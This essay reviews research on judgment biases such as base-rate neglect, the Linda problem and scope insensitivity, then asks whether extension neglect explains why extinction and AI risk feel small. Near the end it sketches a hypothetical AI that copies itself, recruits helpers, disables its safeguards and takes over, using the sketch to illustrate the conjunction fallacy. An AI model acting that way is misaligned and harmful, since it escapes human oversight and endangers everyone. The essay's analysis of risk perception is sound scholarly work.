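The cold-water experiment, by contrast, meets all of Ariely and Loewenstein's conditions. Nobody told the students how long the trials would last, the experimenters controlled the length, and the third trial would repeat the one they chose. The experiment is good evidence that duration neglect can lead people to choose more pain, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Kahneman thinks people mostly evaluate experiences one at a time and therefore often neglect duration. Ariely and Loewenstein point to familiar choices, such as which route to take home, in which people have learned how long each option takes. All three expect people to consider duration when it is explicit, as in a choice between five days on a cruise in first class and two weeks in tourist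 class.

### Base rates

When people predict which category someone belongs to, they tend to give little weight to the number of people in each category, just as they give little weight to duration when they remember pain. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave 114 graduate students in psychology a personality sketch of Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative student with a need for order and little sympathy for other people. The participants ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely Tom was to be in each. A second group ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each, and a third estimated what share of graduate students were in each field.

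The likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with similarity and −0.65 with the estimated size of the fields. More than 95 percent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the estimated shares were 7 percent for computer science and 20 percent for humanities and education. A sufficiently accurate description of Tom could justify this, but the students expected predictions based on this type of personality test to be right only 23 percent of the time.

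The Tom W. results are strong evidence for attribute substitution because a separate group ranked similarity. The negative correlation between judged probability and field size is weaker evidence, since the sketch fitted some of the smaller fields best. In a follow-up with five other sketches, the correlation of judged probability with field size ranged from −0.35 to 0.62, while its correlation with similarity was consistently high.

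Participants judging Tom had to think for themselves about how large each field was. In a stricter test, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate. Participants read five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One group read that 30 of the 100 men were engineers, and the other read that 70 were.

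Bayes' rule gives the correct relation between the two groups' answers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of engineers to lawyers, and the likelihood ratio is how much more often the description would fit an engineer than a lawyer. Suppose a description leads people to answer 50 percent when there are 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The posterior odds are 1 and the prior odds are 30/70, so the likelihood ratio is 70/30. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the same description gives posterior odds of 70/30 × 70/30, or about 5.44, which is a probability of about 84 percent.

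The average answers were 50 percent with 30 engineers and 55 percent with 70. These averages cover all five descriptions, and the correct difference is smaller for a description that points strongly to one profession, so 84 percent is only a rough standard. The description of a man called Dick allows a cleaner comparison because Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to give no clue to his profession. The correct answers were therefore 30 and 70 percent, but the median answer was 50 percent in both groups. When participants had no description, they correctly answered 30 and 70 percent. They evidently knew how to use a base rate but stopped using it when they were given even an uninformative description.

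Later research found base-rate neglect less consistently. Kahneman conceded that neglect of explicitly stated base rates in this kind of experiment is "a fragile finding", but maintained that neglect is robust when people rank many outcomes, as they did for Tom W. Jonathan Koehler went further in a 1996 review, pointing out that base rates affect judgments in many kinds of tasks. He argued that "neglect" is a misleading name because people do adjust their answers toward the base rate, though not far enough.

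Group averages cannot show whether everyone adjusts a little or a few people adjust a lot. If one participant in eight had reported the base rate and the rest had ignored it, the two averages in the engineer and lawyer problem would still have differed by 5 points.

An experiment with 62 volunteers at the University of Saskatchewan suggests that such mixtures are real. Some participants read a description together with a base rate, such as 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and others read only the description. When the description fitted the smaller group, participants who had both tended to give extreme answers. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the base rate, one cluster of answers averaged about 10 and the other about 92. Three-quarters of these participants gave at least one answer on each side, so most of them relied on the description in some problems and on the base rate in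 others.

The experiment also challenges Kahneman's view that intuition supplies the stereotype and deliberate thought brings in the base rate. Base rates affected even the first answers that came to mind, and people who saw them took no longer to give those answers. When participants then had time to reconsider, they were about as likely to move away from the base rate as toward it. But a ratio of 995 to 5 is much harder to overlook than 70 to 30, and each participant answered 18 problems, which probably drew attention to the base rates. Participants were also prompted to answer quickly only after 12 seconds, which left them some time to think.

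A large replication of the original studies would help. *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions* (Chan and Feldman, 2024) describes one that would cover the studies in the 1973 paper. Only the plan appears to be public so far, and its draft results section uses simulated data.

### Sample size and the Linda problem

Bayes' rule also gives the correct answers for the two urns described earlier, one 70 percent red and the other 30 percent red. Each red ball in the sample multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each white ball divides them by the same amount. If the urns were equally likely at the start, then

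odds of the mostly red urn = (7/3)^(red − white)

Three red balls and no white give odds of (7/3)^3, or 12.7 to 1, that the urn is the mostly red one, a probability of about 93 percent. Seven red and three white give odds of (7/3)^4, or 29.6 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. The second sample is the first with four red and three white balls added. Those seven balls favor the mostly red urn, so anyone who becomes less confident after seeing them violates monotonicity.

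In a 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. They asked which would have more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Most people did not choose the smaller hospital, although, by the binomial formula, it would have about 55 such days a year and the larger hospital about 25. In a preregistered experiment with 623 online participants, researchers repeated nine problems from the 1972 paper and replicated the results of eight.

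The survey of psychologists at their own meetings is weaker evidence. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, notes that the original article gives very little detail about its methods and that apparently nobody has replicated it. Syed approved a plan by Hong and Feldman to ask laypeople reworded versions of the questions and vary the sample sizes, which the original survey did not do.

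Psychologists once had a higher opinion of people's statistical intuitions. Lejarraga and Hertwig recount that Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments in 1967 and concluded that probability theory was a good basis for explaining how people make inferences. The hospital problem isolates one factor that people tend to miss. It is a good test of whether they can miss it, but it is a poor guide to how often they go wrong in everyday judgments, so it doesn't show that Peterson and Beach were wrong in general.

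In the Linda problem, participants read about a woman who resembles a typical feminist much more than a typical bank teller. Many judge "feminist bank teller", a conjunction of two descriptions, to be more probable than "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argues that most supposed errors of this kind do not violate probability theory. On one interpretation, probabilities are long-run frequencies, so they do not apply to a single person such as Linda. Gigerenzer also claims that the errors disappear when people estimate frequencies. Hertwig adds that the wording is ambiguous, since "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone who belongs to either group.

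Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested these objections by repeating, with 1,032 participants, an experiment that Hertwig and Kahneman had designed with Barbara Mellers. The questions asked for frequencies, and one version used the wording "and are", which makes clear that the same people must belong to both groups. The effect persisted for Linda but did not appear for a second profile, a man called James.

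Kahneman wrote in 2002 that there were no documented exceptions to the effect when each participant judges only one of the options. The case of James appears to be an exception. The prototype heuristic predicts the effect only if the person resembles the combined description more than the single category, and James may not have. Similarity ratings from a separate group, like those for Tom W., could test this explanation.

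## Whether extension neglect explains why extinction and AI risk feel small

If people offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds or 200,000, they may also feel about the same concern for a disaster that kills thousands of people and one that kills everyone. The main early statement of this argument is Yudkowsky (2006), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, the draft of a chapter that appeared in a 2008 book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and AI is one of the threats it covers, along with engineered viruses and nanotechnological war. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

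1. People's concern about a disaster follows the feeling that a typical victim or scene evokes.
2. That feeling does not grow with the number of victims.
3. Extinction differs from smaller disasters mainly in number, counting the future people who would never live.
4. Concern about extinction therefore falls short of what the numbers warrant.

Yudkowsky writes that the brain "cannot multiply by six billion", and that people are not ten times as determined to prevent 100 million deaths as to prevent 10 million. Counting future people makes the numbers far larger. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10^16 future lives, which is more than a million for every person alive today.

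### Does concern grow with the number of victims?

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for the way feeling weakens as the number of victims grows, and has proposed two versions of it. In the first, each additional life adds less to people's concern than the last. In the second, compassion is strongest for a single victim, begins to fall at two, and eventually collapses. Under the first version, extinction will still worry people more than any smaller disaster, though not by enough, while under the second it could worry them less than a smaller disaster would.

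The best-known evidence for a collapse comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Participants could donate up to $5 of their earnings from another study to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, some read statistics about millions of hungry people, and some read both. People who read only Rokia's story gave far more than people who read only the statistics. Those who read both gave $1.43 on average, not reliably more than the $1.14 from people who read only the statistics.

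Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the comparison with a changed procedure and found no sign that people give more to one identified child than to many statistical victims. They also reanalyzed an earlier review of such experiments and found evidence of publication bias and an average effect of practically zero.

This failed replication weakens the case for a collapse, but it is compatible with the argument about extinction. Maier and colleagues suggest that people are simply insensitive to the number of victims, and the argument depends on that insensitivity. Their comparison can't establish it on its own, because Rokia is both a single person and a named one, while the millions are neither. If people gave more to identified victims and also more to larger groups, the two effects could cancel out.

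In a replication of another well-known experiment, 1,835 Americans read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and said how much of $5 they would give. The treatment cost $500,000 in total either way, so the same money could save eight times as many children in the group. The number of children made no reliable difference to how much people offered. However, the average offer was about $3 and many people offered the full $5, so the $5 limit may have hidden some of the response to the number of children.

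Other results fit a flat response less well. *Helping one or helping many?*, a 2019 review of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found a negative effect of group size. Meier's *Compassion for all* found that appeals for larger groups raised more money on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where people can compare several appeals at once.

The link between feeling and concern is weaker than the argument assumes. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants. More personal details about a child affected people's feelings but did not raise the amounts they said they would donate. Feelings had some influence, because people offered more if they rated their emotions before deciding. But a simple question about number also had a large effect. People who first said what they would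 give to one child offered nearly twice as much for a group of 20 as people asked only about the group.

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, also found that feeling and spending can respond differently to the number of people at risk. They scanned the brains of 25 people, nearly all British, as they read headlines about dangers to between one and tens of thousands of people. For dangers in Britain, brain responses weakened as the number of people rose. Yet when the same participants imagined allocating government money to flood projects, they gave more to save more people. They allocated about £13,000 to save one person in Britain and about £76,000, or £7 per person, to save 10,812.

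The scope elasticity of those allocations is about 0.19, even though each participant saw several projects and could compare them. If concern about disasters followed the same curve, 8 billion deaths would seem only about 3.7 times as bad as 8 million. This is only a rough illustration, because the sample is small and brain activity is an indirect measure of feeling. But a weak response to number would be enough to support the argument's conclusion, even if feelings about a typical victim do not fully explain that response.

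People also respond to proportions, which could make extinction feel worse. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which average support for an airport safety measure was 10.4 out of 20 when it would save 150 lives, but 13.6 when it would save 98 percent of 150 lives. The number 150 is hard to judge alone, while 98 percent is obviously close to the maximum. Extinction would kill 100 percent of humanity, which is just as easy to judge. This effect is not entirely dependable, though. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two older experiments in which people had preferred to save a larger share of those at risk. Two replications of one matched the original result, but three replications of the other found the opposite preference.

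### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Schubert and colleagues studied how people judge extinction itself, using a comparison adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater, because humanity can recover only from near-extinction, but he expected most people to disagree.

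Other groups saw altered versions. One version replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third included an instruction to remember the long-term consequences and a statement that survivors of the 80 percent catastrophe could recover and go on to a long future. A fourth described that future as very long and better than today in every conceivable way. The table gives the percentage who agreed with Parfit, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

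| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The answers to the basic version could come from people who neglect number or from people who count carefully. With 8 billion people alive, the 80 percent catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only living people should therefore find the difference between no catastrophe and the 80 percent catastrophe four times as great as the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. Someone who ignored numbers and pictured the same dying victim in both catastrophes would also find the first difference greater, because the two catastrophes would seem equally bad.

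Counting future people reverses the answer. If 10^16 people could live after a recovery, extinction would end or prevent more than a million times as many lives as the 80 percent catastrophe. So the interpretation of participants' judgments depends on why they left future people out.

Many apparently had not thought about them. The reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, although it included no estimate of how many future people there might be. Schubert and colleagues conclude that answers to the basic version do not necessarily reflect people's considered views. They also found that participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which people score better if they check their first answer, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But participants can guess from a reminder what the researchers think is important, which is the problem Kahneman saw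 in within-subject designs. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and 61 percent of the Americans did not agree with Parfit.

Some of these people may hold a different moral view. In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to neutral. Someone who thinks the world does not get better would not count people who never exist as victims of extinction. Leaving them out would not be extension neglect, because their number isn't relevant to that person's judgment.

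The large effect of describing a very good future doesn't show whether people neglect the number of future lives. The prototype heuristic predicts a strong effect, because the quality of a typical future life is a prototype attribute. But quality should also influence anyone who multiplies it by the number of lives. A proper test would vary the number, for example by telling separate groups that humanity would otherwise survive for another thousand, million or billion years. None of the five versions did this, so their results are better evidence that people overlook the future, or disagree about its moral importance, than that they are insensitive to how many people it might contain.

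### Other explanations for low concern

Human extinction has never happened, so people may have no prototype to judge it by. A defender of the argument could reply that the relevant set is the victims. This seems right for people alive today, because a dying person is easy to picture. But nearly all of the loss in the argument comes from people who would never be born, and they would have no deaths to picture.

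When the catastrophe caused sterility instead of death, the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad doubled. The increase among Americans was smaller and not statistically significant. These results don't necessarily show that picturing dying victims distracts people from the future. Sterility harms the people it affects less than death does, so someone who weighed everything correctly would also give more weight to the future in this version.

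Yudkowsky suggests that very large numbers, such as 500 million deaths, trigger "a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child, he writes, hear about extinction and say that humanity may not deserve to survive. He describes this observation as anecdotal. His suggestion also differs from extension neglect, which predicts that 500 million deaths will feel about as bad as 50 million, whereas a different mode of thinking could make them feel less bad.

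Extinction might also seem improbable because it has no precedent. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where people treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they should worry about. In two earlier surveys cited by Schubert and colleagues, a slight majority did not expect humanity to go extinct, and most of those who did thought it was at least 500 years away. A person with these beliefs can understand how bad extinction would be and still not worry about it.

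People have some reason to distrust forecasts, too. Yudkowsky once gave a 90 percent chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, an estimate he later called "complete gibberish". In one experiment he describes, people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the right answers, but about 43 percent of the answers fell outside those ranges.

Low spending on reducing extinction risk doesn't prove that people care little about it. Everyone benefits from a lower risk, whether or not they helped pay for it, so even worried people have a reason to let others pay. They may also take other people's calm as a sign that there is no emergency.

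AI risk may feel small more because of AI's expected benefits than because people neglect numbers. People tend to judge an unfamiliar technology by one overall feeling, so news about its benefits makes its risks seem smaller. Yudkowsky writes that AI, from which he expected the largest benefits of all, at first gave him "not the least anxiety". Judging risk by such a feeling is attribute substitution, but it doesn't involve the number of lives.

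None of these explanations, including extension neglect, shows how large the risk from AI is. If the risk is tiny, people are right not to worry much, whatever heuristic they used. Yudkowsky similarly warns that a little knowledge of psychology tempts people to diagnose their opponents when they should be checking the facts.

### How the same heuristic can inflate a risk

Judging by resemblance can also make a risk seem larger than it is. Suppose a story describes an AI system that copies itself to other computers, earns money, recruits human helpers, disables its safeguards and finally takes over. The story may seem likely because it is coherent and resembles the AI takeover people expect, just as "feminist bank teller" seems likely for Linda. But each added step makes the whole story less probable. If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance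 of all five is about 33 percent.

People can also offer more for protection against a specific danger than for broader protection that includes it. Yudkowsky describes a study that asked business students about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. The average was $17.19 among those asked about the flight home, $13.90 among those asked about both flights, and $7.44 among those asked about the whole trip. The offers fell even though each policy included all the coverage of the one before, which violates monotonicity. By analogy, people might pay more to prevent one vivid AI disaster than to reduce the risk of disasters in general.

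Any one of many possible disasters could cause extinction, so the overall chance is higher than the chance from any single disaster. If there are seven independent threats, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 52 percent. People tend to underestimate combined chances like this. The same person could therefore overestimate the chance of a detailed AI takeover scenario and underestimate the overall chance of extinction. People can also put too much trust in a detailed reassurance if safety depends on every part of it being true.

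### Does AI risk feel small?

People do not always report the low concern that the argument tries to explain. Of the 183 Americans in the separate study by Schubert and colleagues, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad. On seven-point scales, they averaged 6.0 on how strongly it needs to be prevented, and 5.4 on how important it is to fund prevention compared with areas such as education and health care, where 4 meant equally important. However, respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and the survey had just drawn their attention to extinction. The other 22 percent may not have been neglecting anything. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project on public views of catastrophic risks including AI, starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it.

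Opinion surveys about AI need to separate worry from priority. A person can say they are very worried about AI when asked only about AI, and still rank it below prices or health care when asked what the government should do first. Neither answer is a good test of extension neglect. Someone who pictures a single victim of an AI disaster may be very worried, but no more worried about the death of everyone than about the death of thousands. And someone who gives the number of deaths its full weight may still rank AI low because they think a disaster is unlikely.

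A better test would name AI as the cause and vary the number of lives at stake. Schubert and colleagues deliberately left the cause of their catastrophes unspecified, so their results don't show how people think about AI specifically. Researchers could tell separate groups that an AI failure would kill a thousand people, a million or everyone. They would need to state the same probability each time, since people may assume that larger disasters are less likely. A seven-point scale of concern would be a poor measure, because if a thousand deaths already received the top score, extinction couldn't score higher. Asking how much extra tax people would pay to prevent the failure would leave more room for the answers to differ.
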